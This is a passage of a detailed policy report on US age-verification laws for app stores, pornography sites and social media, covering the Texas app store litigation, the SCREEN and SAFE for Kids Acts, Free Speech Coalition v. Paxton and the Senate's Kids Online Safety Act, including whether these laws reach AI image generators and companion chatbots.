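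California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires much less of users. A parent setting up a child's phone enters a birth date or an age, the operating system converts it into an age band, and apps request the band as a signal. The age is self-declared without proof, though a parent is often holding the device during setup. The law doesn't require parental consent for downloads, but the signal gives developers actual knowledge of a user's age band, as it would under the federal bill. Google and Meta, which disagree about app store verification, both supported the California bill.

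### The Texas case

Texas passed its App Store Accountability Act, SB 2420, in 2025, to take effect on January 1, 2026. CCIA sued on October 16, 2025, as did Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a youth advocacy group, and two minors. Both sets of plaintiffs argued that the law violated the First Amendment. Judge Robert Pitman, a federal trial judge in Austin, heard both cases on December 16 and blocked the law a week later. Texas appealed the same day, according to the National Law Review.

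Pitman compared the law to requiring bookstores to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before a child can buy a book. He applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, under which a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He did so partly because Texas had waived parental consent for certain emergency services apps and for apps from nonprofits that run standardized admissions tests. In his view, those exceptions made the law's reach depend on an app's content. He also found several terms too vague and barred Texas from enforcing the law against anyone.

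On May 28, 2026, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted the block in a two-paragraph order that gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposes all online age authentication mandates, objected in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that an unexplained order changes the status quo and is almost impossible to appeal.

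The Fifth Circuit judges explained their reasons a week later in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*. They thought Texas was likely to win, mainly because they saw an app store as a place of business. They reasoned that a listing proposes a transaction even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange and accept terms that may waive their right to sue. Courts review limits on such speech under intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a reasonable fit between a law and an important goal. The judges found that fit between age checks and protecting children's privacy and safety. In a footnote, they suggested that the law might not regulate speech at all.

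They disagreed with Pitman on nearly everything else. In their view, the two exceptions applied only to parental consent, so they could not make the whole law content-based, and a court could strike them out if necessary. The terms he considered vague had ordinary meanings. They also said he had no power to protect companies that had not sued, except perhaps identified CCIA members. That limit might not help Texas much, because a court could still protect Apple and Google.

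The order was a prediction about the appeal, and one of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the sentence granting the stay. The order's weakest point is that its commercial reasoning could also apply to a newspaper's website, which has terms of service and collects readers' data. NetChoice (2026), another technology trade group, warned in a brief to the Supreme Court that the appeals court's approach could turn much of the internet into "commercial speech". The judges' best answer is that Texas regulates the download, not the app's content, although someone who can't download an app can't read what is in it.

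Apple began checking ages in its App Store in Texas on June 4 (Washenko, 2026, *Apple begins requiring age verification for App Store use in Texas*). People opening new accounts had to confirm their age, and minors needed parental consent. *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that existing accounts were exempt and that developers had to build in four Apple software tools or risk a $10,000 penalty. On June 8, White House officials were discussing app store accountability with advocates in Washington.

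CCIA and the students asked the Supreme Court on June 10 to restore Pitman's block. CCIA argued in its petition that no state had ever "required its citizens to prove their age before reading a newspaper", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court urged to block Texas app store age verification law* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito asked Texas to respond, and on July 6 the Court refused the request in a single sentence, according to WLF's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026), a notice from a legal foundation that had backed the challengers. The refusal left the law in force during the appeal, but the Court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

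The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal itself on August 4. *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether an app store is more like a bookstore, which has strong First Amendment protection, or a shopping mall full of different shops. They seemed to be considering whether to return the case to Pitman. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, so Texas could still enforce the law.

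A separate case with a nearly identical name could affect the outcome. On October 28 the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) and threw out a July decision by three of its judges. That case concerns the SCOPE Act, an earlier Texas law on minors' use of digital services. The full court's ruling on scrutiny would bind any later panel that hears the app store case.

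A federal version would face a somewhat different legal challenge. Neither congressional text has the exceptions for emergency services and tests, so opponents would lose one of the arguments that persuaded Pitman. Without those exceptions, though, a 16-year-old would need a parent's permission to download a crisis line's app. The House text would also send every constitutional challenge to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and require anyone contesting the Act itself to sue within 60 days of enactment, long before any store had to comply. Opponents would also have to address *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 ruling in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites.

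### Stores or apps

Meta has campaigned since 2023 for laws that put the age check in the app store. It argues that parents shouldn't have to repeat the same process for dozens of apps, and that a family is safer giving proof of age to one company than to many. Parents' advocates add that a parent can still say no at the store. Senator Mike Lee's office calls existing parental controls "often ineffective, inaccessible, and easy to circumvent" in *App Store Accountability Act*, a summary of his bill. The American Principles Project, which attended the June meeting at the White House, called the May order "a landmark victory for Texas parents" in *Court Clears Path for Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2026).

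Lee's summary overstates the privacy protection in his bill. It describes a ban on retaining, sharing or selling age category data "for any reason", but the bill lets stores keep what they need for compliance records and requires them to share the category with developers.

Apple and Google reply that most apps don't need to know anyone's age, and that someone who wants a weather forecast would have to prove she is an adult because other people use social media. Google has also objected to sending children's age bands to huge numbers of developers, some of them untrustworthy. The House text would limit what developers may do with the data, though a dishonest developer might ignore the limits. Both companies have an interest in avoiding the work and the liability, which Meta has an interest in passing to them.

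Civil liberties groups object to age checks wherever they happen. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance called age verification dangerous "at any level of the tech stack" in *Watchdog Sounds Alarm on Reckless ‘Online Safety’ Bills* (2026). Even the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which wants Congress to override state AI laws, opposed this approach in Texas. Its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) accused the state of making private companies gatekeepers to protected speech.

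Checking ages at the app store could reduce data collection if Congress or the states require companion apps, social networks and pornography apps to verify ages anyway, because one check could replace several. Without such laws, it would mostly add checks and so increase data collection, because few apps now ask for proof of age.

Meta's position is less convincing on accuracy. A social network has data on whom its users talk to, what they post and when they are online, and can often use it to recognize a 12-year-old whom the store has labeled an adult. The House text lets a developer override the store's age signal only with "clear and convincing evidence", and it protects a developer that relies on the signal in good faith. A company that doubted the signal would therefore have good reason to accept it anyway.

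Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed dividing responsibility for age checks between app stores and apps. His Parents Over Platforms Act was one of 19 bills that a House subcommittee considered at a hearing, according to *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress* (Sieff, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm that represents the Texas students. Broadly, stores would ask for a user's age and pass on a signal, while apps that treat minors differently would stay responsible for finding out which users are minors. This approach is closer to California's law than to Lee's bill, and the weather app's users would not have to prove their age.

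The full House Energy and Commerce Committee instead approved the App Store Accountability Act on March 5, 2026, by 26 votes to 23. The margin was narrow for a children's safety bill. Sammy's Law, which would give parents' monitoring software access to their children's social media accounts, passed 36 to 16 at the same session, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*.

In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Auchincloss (2026) called the session a "Meta markup". He argued that an actual knowledge standard and preemption would cancel out the protections on offer and stop lawsuits like one a town in his district had joined against Meta. His objections fit the app store bill poorly, and he may have had another bill in mind. The app store bill leaves contract and tort law alone, and the store's signal would give Meta actual knowledge of the age category of anyone who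 installed Instagram, though not of a teenager who opened it in a browser.

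## Age checks for pornography sites

An app store check would do little about pornography sites. Apple and Google don't allow pornographic apps in their stores, so people open these sites in a browser, which would not send the sites an age signal. That gap helps explain why family groups pressed Blackburn and the White House in June 2026 to add the SCREEN Act, another of Senator Mike Lee's bills. The groups also argued that adding the bill could win votes in the House, according to a source who spoke to Mitchell. A poll commissioned by the American Principles Project had found that 81% of Americans favored age checks for pornography, so Democrats who opposed the package would risk taking an unpopular position.

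### What the SCREEN Act would require

Lee introduced his bill, the *Shielding Children's Retinas from Egregious Exposure on the Net Act* (2025), in the U.S. Senate in February 2025. It covers any online service that, in the regular course of business and with the aim of profit, creates, hosts or makes available content that is "harmful to minors". Its definitions do not use the term "pornography site", and a service can be covered even if such content is not its main business and earns it no money.

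"Harmful to minors" is a legal category for sexual material that the government may keep from children even though adults have a right to see it. The bill limits the category to pictures, films and other visual depictions. The material must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, show sexual acts or genitals in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, all judged by its effect on minors. The definition also includes obscenity and child pornography, which adults have no right to distribute.

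The bill could cover Reddit, which knowingly hosts a great deal of pornography alongside everything else, because it has no minimum share of content that would exempt a site. Critics say the bill covers most of the internet. EFF argued that "even a single piece" of explicit content could trigger the duty, and named Netflix, Reddit, Discord and Bluesky as services the bill might reach. 404 Media's *The SCREEN Act is a Christian Nationalist Nightmare* made the same argument. The single-piece claim goes too far, because one stray upload to a site that bans pornography is hardly part of its regular course of business. Netflix also has a good defense, since most films with sex scenes have some artistic value.

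A covered service would have a year from enactment to start checking ages. It could use any technology that determined whether a user was "more likely than not" a minor, a low standard of proof that a face scan could probably meet. Asking users to confirm that they are adults would not be enough. The service could hire an outside firm to run the checks but would stay liable for them, and it would have to publish its process.

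The bill is inconsistent about how much of a service minors may use. One clause requires a service to keep minors away from harmful content, while another requires it to ensure that its users "are not minors." The two clauses have the same effect on a site that carries only pornography, but on Reddit the second would also bar a 16-year-old from the chemistry forums.

Services would also have to check users who connect through a known virtual private network (VPN), which hides a person's location, unless they could determine that the user was outside the United States. Inserra (2026), in *Senate Social Media Bills Aim to Protect Kids But Attack Free Speech*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, pointed out that this would affect foreigners. A woman in Toronto who uses a VPN for privacy might have to prove her age under American law because the site couldn't tell where she was.

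The rules for handling age-check data are fairly loose. A service would have to secure the data and could keep it only as long as the check reasonably requires, or as long as is "minimally necessary to demonstrate compliance". The text has no outright ban on selling the data. The FTC would audit services regularly, issue guidance within 180 days and treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. The Act would not give states or parents a right to sue.

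### The one-third threshold and Senator Banks's bill

On June 10, two days after the White House meeting, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced a competing bill, the SAFE for Kids Act, although he had also cosponsored Lee's bill. Five days later, the American Principles Project (2026) published a letter in which conservative leaders urged every senator to cosponsor it.

Mitchell reported that child safety groups thought Banks's bill stronger than the House version of the SCREEN Act. She said that preemption language and a requirement that 30% of a site's content be pornographic had "watered down" the House version. The 30% figure is slightly wrong. The text that the House passed on June 29 as part of its KIDS Act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), applies where "more than one-third" of a site's material is sexual material harmful to minors. Banks's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Safety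 and Age Filtering Enforcement for Kids Act of 2026* (2026), has the same threshold, which the Office of Senator Banks (2026) listed among the bill's key provisions, so the threshold can't be a reason to prefer his bill.

Preemption was a better reason in mid-June. The draft that a House subcommittee approved in December 2025 would have overridden state age verification laws, according to Free Speech Coalition's *SCREEN Act (2025)*, a summary by the adult industry's trade association. The text that passed lets states protect minors more strongly. The remaining differences are mostly about data and punishment:

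| | SCREEN Act, Senate text of 2025 | SCREEN Act, House text of June 2026 | SAFE for Kids Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sexual material needed | No minimum | More than one-third | More than one-third, as the FTC determines |
| Kind of material | Visual only | Visual only | "Any material" |
| Data from the check | Site may keep the minimum needed to show compliance | Site may keep only what the check strictly needs | No retention or sale |
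| Who could enforce | FTC | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC, Justice Department and private individuals |

Banks's bill would make knowing violations a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Fines for a company could reach $1.5 million if, for example, at least 100,000 minors had gained access. Parents could sue for punitive damages. The flat ban on keeping data would protect users, but a site facing prosecution might have few records to show that it had checked anyone.

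The bill imposes penalties but may accept weak proof of age. It allows an ID, transaction records, another reliable method or "digital identification", meaning stored information that gives a "reasonable indication" of someone's age. Free Speech Coalition's *SAFE for Kids Act* suggests that this could include an age signal from the user's device. If so, a site might satisfy the bill with a signal based on a birth date that someone typed in while setting up a phone.

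The House text expressly does not require a government ID. It replaces the VPN rule with a duty to take "reasonable measures" against circumvention. It keeps minors away only from the sexual material, so the 16-year-old could still read a covered site's other pages. Under a clause covering the whole KIDS Act, nothing in the Act requires a company to collect age information that it doesn't already collect "in the normal course of business". Most pornography sites in states without an age verification law collect none, so they could argue that they don't have to verify age. A court would probably not let a general clause cancel the specific duty to verify, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

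### The state laws

In 2022, Louisiana passed the first modern state law requiring pornography sites to check ages. By 404 Media's count, half the states had such a requirement when Missouri's took effect on November 30, 2025. The total had reached 27 by August 2026, according to a coalition of advocacy groups cited in Berkemeyer's *The Dems Who Sided With ‘Big Porn’ Instead Of Parents*. No newer tally was available in early December 2026, so 27 is best read as a minimum. Counts also vary depending on whether they include requirements like Missouri's, which the attorney general issued as a regulation without a new statute.

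Most of these laws follow Louisiana's pattern. They apply to commercial sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check visitors' ages using a digital or government ID, or transaction data such as mortgage or employment records. They may not keep the identifying information, and news organizations are typically exempt. Some states have the attorney general enforce the law, while others rely on private lawsuits.

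A few states don't follow the one-third rule. Kansas set its threshold at a quarter. South Dakota and Wyoming have no threshold, so their laws are the closest state models for Lee's bill. Banks's bill largely copies the Texas law.

The coalition argued that a federal age verification law is needed for children in states that don't have one. A teenager in Texas can now evade the checks by using a VPN to appear to be in one of those states, but under a federal law he would have to appear to be abroad.

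### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

Texas passed its law, H.B. 1181, in 2023, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day and up to $250,000 more if minors gained access. The Free Speech Coalition and several site operators sued. A federal trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The Fifth Circuit then allowed the age checks under rational-basis review, the most lenient constitutional test, which requires only that a law be reasonably related to a legitimate aim.

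The Supreme Court upheld the age checks in June 2025 by six votes to three, but it rejected both tests. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny instead. He began with *Ginsberg v. New York*, a 1968 case in which the Court had let states forbid the sale of sexual magazines to minors. He reasoned that if a state may set an age limit, it may also enforce it in the ordinary way, by requiring proof of age, as shops do for alcohol. In his view, adults' right to see the material did not include a right to avoid proving their age. The burden on them was therefore incidental to a rule aimed at children, and Texas did not have to prove that it had chosen the least restrictive means.

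The majority had to address *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, a 2004 decision in which the Court kept a federal law on online pornography blocked because filtering software might work as well with less harm to speech. Thomas wrote that the earlier law was different because it made publishing a crime and treated age checks only as a defense. He also thought the internet had changed too much since then for the older cases to settle the question.

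Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Court should apply strict scrutiny, as it had in four earlier cases, because the law singled out speech by its content and made it harder for adults to reach. She accepted that Texas might pass that test, but thought the state should have to show that it couldn't protect children equally well while burdening adults less. She also thought the comparison with showing ID in a shop was poor, since a clerk glances at a license and hands it back, while a website receives information about a person's identity and viewing habits that it could pass on.

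Lee wrote his bill four months before the ruling, and its findings address the older, stricter test. They cite evidence that filters miss one in ten pornography sites that people visit on purpose, and that only 39% of parents use filters. They conclude that age verification is the "least restrictive means". After *Paxton*, a law like the Texas one no longer has to meet that standard.

The ruling less clearly supports Lee's own text. The majority's reasoning depends on minors having no right to the material behind the check. That holds fairly well for a site devoted to pornography. But an adult who opens Reddit to read about tomatoes wants something that even a child may read, and a 16-year-old shut out of the whole site would lose access to speech that the Constitution protects for him too. Senator Cruz compared the bill to the Texas law, and Inserra replied that the Texas law had the one-third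 threshold. The Court did not hold that a threshold is required, but Inserra has the better argument, because without a threshold the burden on other speech is hard to call incidental.

For the same reason, *Paxton* offers only limited support for the other age checks that advocates discussed in June. App stores carry mostly apps that children have a right to use. The GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots even when the conversation isn't sexual, and in 2011 the Court refused to let California create a similar First Amendment exception for violent video games.

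### Image generators and sexual chatbots

None of the three texts mentions AI in its definitions of sexual material, so whether they cover AI services depends on more general wording. The Senate's SCREEN Act applies to services that "create, host, or make available" a "visual depiction" of an "actual or simulated sexual act". A website that makes pornographic pictures on request easily fits that wording. A general image generator that forbids sexual output would probably fall outside it, even if the generator produced a few such pictures despite the ban. If the generator added an adult mode, it would probably have to check every user's age.

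The House text is harder to apply because its test is whether more than one-third of "the material made available" is sexual. A generator's pictures don't exist until someone requests them, and the text doesn't specify whether to count past outputs or something else. A company might also argue that it did not "knowingly" make available a picture that no employee had seen. That argument would be weak for a site that advertises pornographic images, and weaker still if the site displayed them in a public gallery.

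Neither version of the SCREEN Act covers text. Both refer to material that "depicts, describes, or represents" sexual acts, but they first limit that material to visual depictions. A companion chatbot that wrote explicit role-play for a 14-year-old would therefore fall outside both versions unless it also sent pictures.

Banks's bill might cover the role-play. It applies to "any material" that "principally consists of descriptions of" sexual displays or depictions, and it defines publishing broadly enough to include sending information to one person. But the wording is awkward, and a court could decide that a written scene is not a description of a "display". The bill also covers only material on an "internet website", so a chatbot available only as an app might not be covered. If most of a companion's conversations were innocent, the companion would fall below the one-third threshold. Adding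 either bill to the June package would so have been a poor substitute for adding the GUARD Act.

### The vote that did not count

The Senate Commerce Committee voted 15 to 13 for the SCREEN Act on August 5, 2026, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against. The vote did not send the bill to the full Senate. Senate rules require a majority of a committee's members to be physically present when it reports a bill, and the committee announced that "a revote will be needed". Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, also reported that the bill failed for lack of a quorum, although the article later mistakenly lists it among the bills that advanced. Berkemeyer counted eight absent members, but that can't fully explain the failure, because the other 20 of the 28 members would have been a quorum.

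The committee voted on a substitute by Senator John Curtis of Utah, and its wording may differ from the 2025 text. Two days after the vote, Inserra still described a bill with a VPN rule and no content threshold. Berkemeyer described a ban on retaining or selling users' data, which the 2025 text lacks, so Curtis may have tightened the privacy terms.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said she could not support the bill "as written today", according to Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*. Her wording leaves room for a narrower version, and leading House Democrats had backed the KIDS Act with its one-third threshold. McGrady (2026), in *Little Agreement on AV Bills as U.S. House Advances KIDS Act*, reported for the adult industry's trade press that Republicans in the two chambers could not agree on an approach.

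The Free Speech Coalition, which had organized thousands of calls to Congress, took some of the credit for the result. The calls don't seem to have changed any Republican votes, though, and the immediate obstacle was attendance. In the group's *SCREEN Act Fails to Advance out of Senate Committee*, executive director Alison Boden said that the industry also wanted minors off its sites, but that checks run by each site "drive users to noncompliant foreign sites". Searches found no later committee vote up to early December 2026, so the Senate bill appears to still be in committee.

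## Social media and the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate's version of KOSA by voice vote at the session where the SCREEN Act stalled. Accounts of the June package mention this bill more consistently than any other, but it is the only one of the four candidates that would not require age checks. Its critics expect companies to start checking ages anyway.

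The committee replaced the original text, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), with a substitute by Blackburn. A briefing from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), describes the substitute's main features. These features closely follow the 2025 text, though finer details may have changed.

### What platforms would have to do

KOSA covers online platforms, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. The 2025 text defines an online platform as a service that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content", such as Instagram or Reddit. The bill exempts email, nonprofits, schools, libraries and most news and sports sites. It defines a minor as anyone under 17.

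The central provision is a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. It applies to design features, meaning anything that encourages minors to use a service more often or for longer. Infinite scrolling, notifications and filters that alter a user's appearance are among the examples. A platform would have to use reasonable care in designing them to prevent and mitigate these harms to minors:

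- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior;
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose the symptoms and they are related to compulsive use;
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use;
- severe threats or violence and, in the 2025 text, severe online harassment;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling;
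- financial harm from deceptive practices.

Under the 2025 text, the duty of care applies only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and the design feature contributed to it. A platform doesn't have to stop minors from deliberately searching for content. A girl who searched for extreme diet videos could still find them, but the company might be liable if autoplay kept showing her more after she had stopped searching. Only the FTC could enforce the duty of care, though state attorneys general could enforce most of the other duties.

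Those other duties include protective settings for users the platform knows are minors. The platform would have to limit who can contact them, hide their personal data, restrict the sharing of their location, and curb features such as autoplay. Minors could also turn off personalized recommendations. Each safeguard would default to the most protective level the platform offers, unless a parent chose otherwise. Parents could see a teenager's settings, restrict purchases, and limit time on the service. For a child under 13, they could also change the settings.

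KOSA would not require teenagers to get a parent's permission to open a social media account. Several states no longer let 14-year-olds open one without it.

### Whether it covers AI chatbots

KOSA probably doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots. ChatGPT is not a game, a video service, or mainly a forum where users share content. The closest category is "messaging application", which the 2025 text doesn't define, but the term ordinarily means an app in which people write to each other. The Senate Commerce Committee also addressed chatbots in two separate bills at the same session, which suggests its members didn't expect KOSA to cover them.

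A chatbot inside a covered service, such as Snapchat's My AI, could count as a design feature under the duty of care if it encouraged teenagers to spend more time on the app. So could an AI character in an online game. A companion service where users publish characters for others to talk to is harder to classify. It might qualify as a forum for user-generated content, but the company could argue that its users mostly come for private conversations with software.

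This gap gave advocates good reason to ask for the GUARD Act in June even though KOSA was already in the package.

### The knowledge standard and the disclaimer

The default settings depend on what a platform knows about a user. KOSA uses the same standard as the CHATBOT Act, which counts implied as well as actual knowledge. The 2025 text requires regulators to rely on "competent and reliable evidence" when they decide what a platform knew.

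The FTC would have to issue guidance on that test, with examples. Under the 2025 text, the guidance would be due within 18 months of enactment. Most of the duties would begin at the 18-month mark, so companies might not receive the guidance until the day they had to comply. The guidance would not bind the FTC or the courts.

KOSA does not legally require age checks. Both the 2025 text and the amended version disclaim any duty to "implement an age gating or age verification functionality". Under the 2025 text, a platform also need not collect age data that it doesn't already collect in the normal course of business.

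The 2025 text orders a study of age verification by devices and operating systems, which Blackburn later included in her March 2026 draft. The Congressional Research Service does not mention the study in its comparison of the amended bill with the House version, so it is unclear whether the amended bill still includes it. The study would have fit awkwardly into the June package because the agencies would have reported a year after enactment, just as the Senate version of Lee's app store bill began requiring Apple and Google to verify ages.

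### Why critics expect age checks anyway

Critics argue that a company liable for harm to minors has to find out which of its users are minors, even if the bill says it doesn't require age verification. Joe Mullin made this argument in a June 2026 article under Techdirt's *kids act* tag. He acknowledged that the KOSA section of the House's package includes such a disclaimer, but wrote that it "starts to look hollow" beside the rest of the bill. He predicted that many companies would decide that checking everyone's age was the safest course. He was writing about the House package, which combines several sets of age rules, so his argument needs some adjustment to apply to the Senate bill.

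The Senate bill's default settings apply only to known minors, which, as under the CHATBOT Act, gives a company some reason to avoid learning users' ages. But the duty of care in the 2025 text protects minors whether or not the platform can identify them, so a company could not avoid that duty by not knowing who is a minor.

A company could therefore comply in two main ways. It could make the risky feature safer for everyone, or it could find out which users are young and change the feature only for them. The Congressional Research Service expects that some operators would verify ages and others would make changes for all users. The choice would probably depend on the business. A small hobby forum might turn off autoplay for everyone, while a large social network that earns money from the time adults spend scrolling has a strong reason to sort its users by age.

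The sponsors reply that the bill does not require age verification, and its text supports them. The knowledge test is based on the circumstances a company already faces, and no regulator could penalize a company merely for failing to ask for ID. The largest platforms also already sort users by age. Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat offer protections for teenagers, and Meta uses software to look for teenagers who signed up with an adult's birth date.

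This reply answers the claim that KOSA mandates age checks but not the prediction that it would encourage them. The prediction is persuasive for large platforms, partly because the bill would require those with more than ten million monthly users in the United States to undergo an independent audit every year. Under the 2025 text, the auditor must consider "indicia or inferences of age" as well as the ages users give. If an audit found many apparent 12-year-olds among users who said they were adults, the company would find it much harder to claim it didn't know they were children.

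Companies would not necessarily have to check everyone's ID, though. As with the CHATBOT Act, a company could rely mostly on estimating age from behavior, but this creates its own privacy problems because it requires analyzing what people do. Liu reported that David Inserra of the Cato Institute warned of new privacy risks in a statement to the press.

### A platform with no birth dates

Suppose a photo-sharing app asks new users only for an email address. One of them, Owen, is 14. He follows his middle school's accounts and is rarely online during school hours. In March he posts a picture of a birthday cake, and a dozen friends wish him a happy 14th.

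The company probably has no actual knowledge of Owen's age unless an employee has read the post or his mother has written to complain. But anyone who looked at his account would conclude that he was a minor, so the FTC would have a good argument that the circumstances implied knowledge. The company would reply that nobody had looked. The 2025 text doesn't settle whether unread information on a server counts, and the FTC's guidance would have to address this kind of problem. The company's position would be much weaker if its advertising software had put Owen in a group of users aged 13 to 15.

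If the company does know, it has to switch Owen to the protective settings, offer his mother the parental tools and stop showing him alcohol ads. It doesn't have to ask for his birth date or his passport.

Suppose the account belongs instead to a 31-year-old teacher at the same school, who posts pictures of her students' birthday cakes. The software misclassifies her as a student and restricts her account. She will want to prove that she is an adult, and the company will probably offer her a selfie check or an ID upload. KOSA could therefore lead to age verification for adults whose behavior looks young, even though the bill doesn't require it.

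A third user, also 14, follows only football teams and never mentions school. The company has no evidence of his age, so it would not have to give him special settings. It would still have to use reasonable care in designing its notifications and autoplay, because some of its users are bound to be minors.

The June package could have changed all three cases. If it had included the App Store Accountability Act, the store's age signal would have established what the company knew about a user's age, and KOSA's disclaimer would have mattered much less. How well the signal fit KOSA would have depended on which version of the act Congress chose. The House text's age categories match KOSA's definition of a minor. Lee's text groups 16- and 17-year-olds together, so a platform could not tell from the signal whether KOSA's protections applied to a user in that group.

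### State laws on social media accounts

Several states have gone further than KOSA by requiring platforms to verify ages or get a parent's consent before a minor can have an account. NetChoice has challenged most of these laws. Loeb & Loeb listed their status in June 2026, and some appeals may have moved since then:

| Status in June 2026 | State | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Mississippi | Age verification, and a parent's consent for anyone under 18 |
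| In force | Tennessee | Age verification, and a parent's consent for anyone under 18 |
| In force | Florida | No accounts under 14; a parent's consent at 14 and 15 |
| In force | Ohio | A parent's consent for anyone under 16 |
| Partly in force | California | A parent's consent before a minor can receive an "addictive feed" |
| Blocked | Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana | Age verification and a parent's consent |
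| Blocked | Utah | Age checks and protective settings for minors |
| Blocked | Virginia | A one-hour daily limit for anyone under 16 |
| Due July 1, 2026, but challenged | Nebraska | Age verification and a parent's consent |
| Awaiting final rules | New York | Age checks or a parent's consent before an addictive feed |

Trial judges have blocked most of these laws, while appeals courts have increasingly let them take effect. In Mississippi, a trial judge blocked the law in June 2025, and the Fifth Circuit lifted the block a month later. The Supreme Court refused to intervene that summer, leaving the law in force without ruling on whether it was constitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional, but he agreed with the refusal because NetChoice had not shown that it would suffer enough harm while the appeal continued.

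In November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its law. Two of the three judges thought the law probably regulated addictive features, not the content of speech, and so had to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny. The same court has been asked to review the Georgia case, so Georgia's law has better prospects than its place in the table suggests.

On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit threw out a permanent injunction against Ohio's law. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court found that NetChoice lacked standing to sue and that the law did not violate the First Amendment. A court that finds no standing normally does not go on to decide the constitutional question, so later challengers may argue that the First Amendment finding carries little weight. In Tennessee, the trial judge had refused to block that state's law.

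Some legislatures have kept trying after courts blocked their laws. In Arkansas, a judge permanently blocked the state's 2023 law, the legislature amended it, and a court blocked the amended version in April 2026. A court had already blocked a separate Arkansas law on platform design in December 2025. Judges who have blocked age verification and consent laws generally reason that a state can't put such a barrier in front of so much lawful speech. Courts continued to block these laws after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, including in Louisiana and Virginia, because that case concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see.

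In 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of California's law on addictive feeds in force but declined to decide whether the law's age assurance rules were constitutional, because they would not take effect until January 2027. Until then, the limits on feeds apply only to users whom a company actually knows to be minors. After that, a company must reasonably determine that a user is not a minor before showing them an addictive feed without parental consent.

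A second group of state laws, called age-appropriate design codes, resembles KOSA more closely. California's code requires companies to estimate the ages of young users or give everyone the protections meant for children. KOSA would implicitly create roughly the same choice. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice had not justified blocking the entire age estimation rule, although the case continues. South Carolina's code, which requires reasonable care in designing features for minors, took effect in February 2026. NetChoice sued within days, but by June no court had blocked the law.

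These cases suggest that KOSA would have a better chance in court than a federal age verification mandate for social media. KOSA does not require an age check before people can use a platform, so challengers could not make the argument that has most often defeated the state laws. But the Congressional Research Service notes that, based on the state litigation, commentators expect First Amendment challenges to the bill's definition of a covered platform. A judge could also conclude that the law depends on content because it exempts news and sports sites.

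KOSA on its own would leave the state laws in place, because it preempts only laws that conflict with it and lets states give minors stronger protections. Any broader preemption in the June package would have had to come from other text.

### The votes

Blackburn and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced KOSA in February 2022. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, together with a children's privacy bill, but it stalled in the House. The three senators who voted no were Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican; Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat; and Mike Lee, whose app store and pornography bills later figured in the June talks.

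The leaders of both parties in the Senate joined the sponsors in reintroducing the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2025. The bill had 75 cosponsors by August 5, 2026, when the Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote. Casper described the vote as unanimous, but a voice vote doesn't record how each senator voted. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (Blackburn and Blumenthal, 2026), the sponsors celebrated "broad, bipartisan support" for a duty of care.

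In a statement the same day, Markey (2026) still warned that officials could turn the bill against LGBTQ+ young people, and he accused the FTC of already targeting transgender children. The 2025 text bars the government from enforcing the duty of care on the basis of users' viewpoints. That is a real protection, but a challenger would have to prove that the government acted because of viewpoint. CCIA, the trade group that sued over the Texas app store law, opposed KOSA, telling the committee that the bill's standards were vague.

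On September 30 the sponsors tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Paul objected, arguing that an "unprecedented duty of care" would lead platforms to stifle speech that the First Amendment protects (Ibrahim, 2026, *Rand Paul Was Right To Block the Senate's Attempt To Censor the Internet*). He had made nearly the same speech in July 2024, which the Congressional Record printed under the heading of an unrelated bill, *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024).

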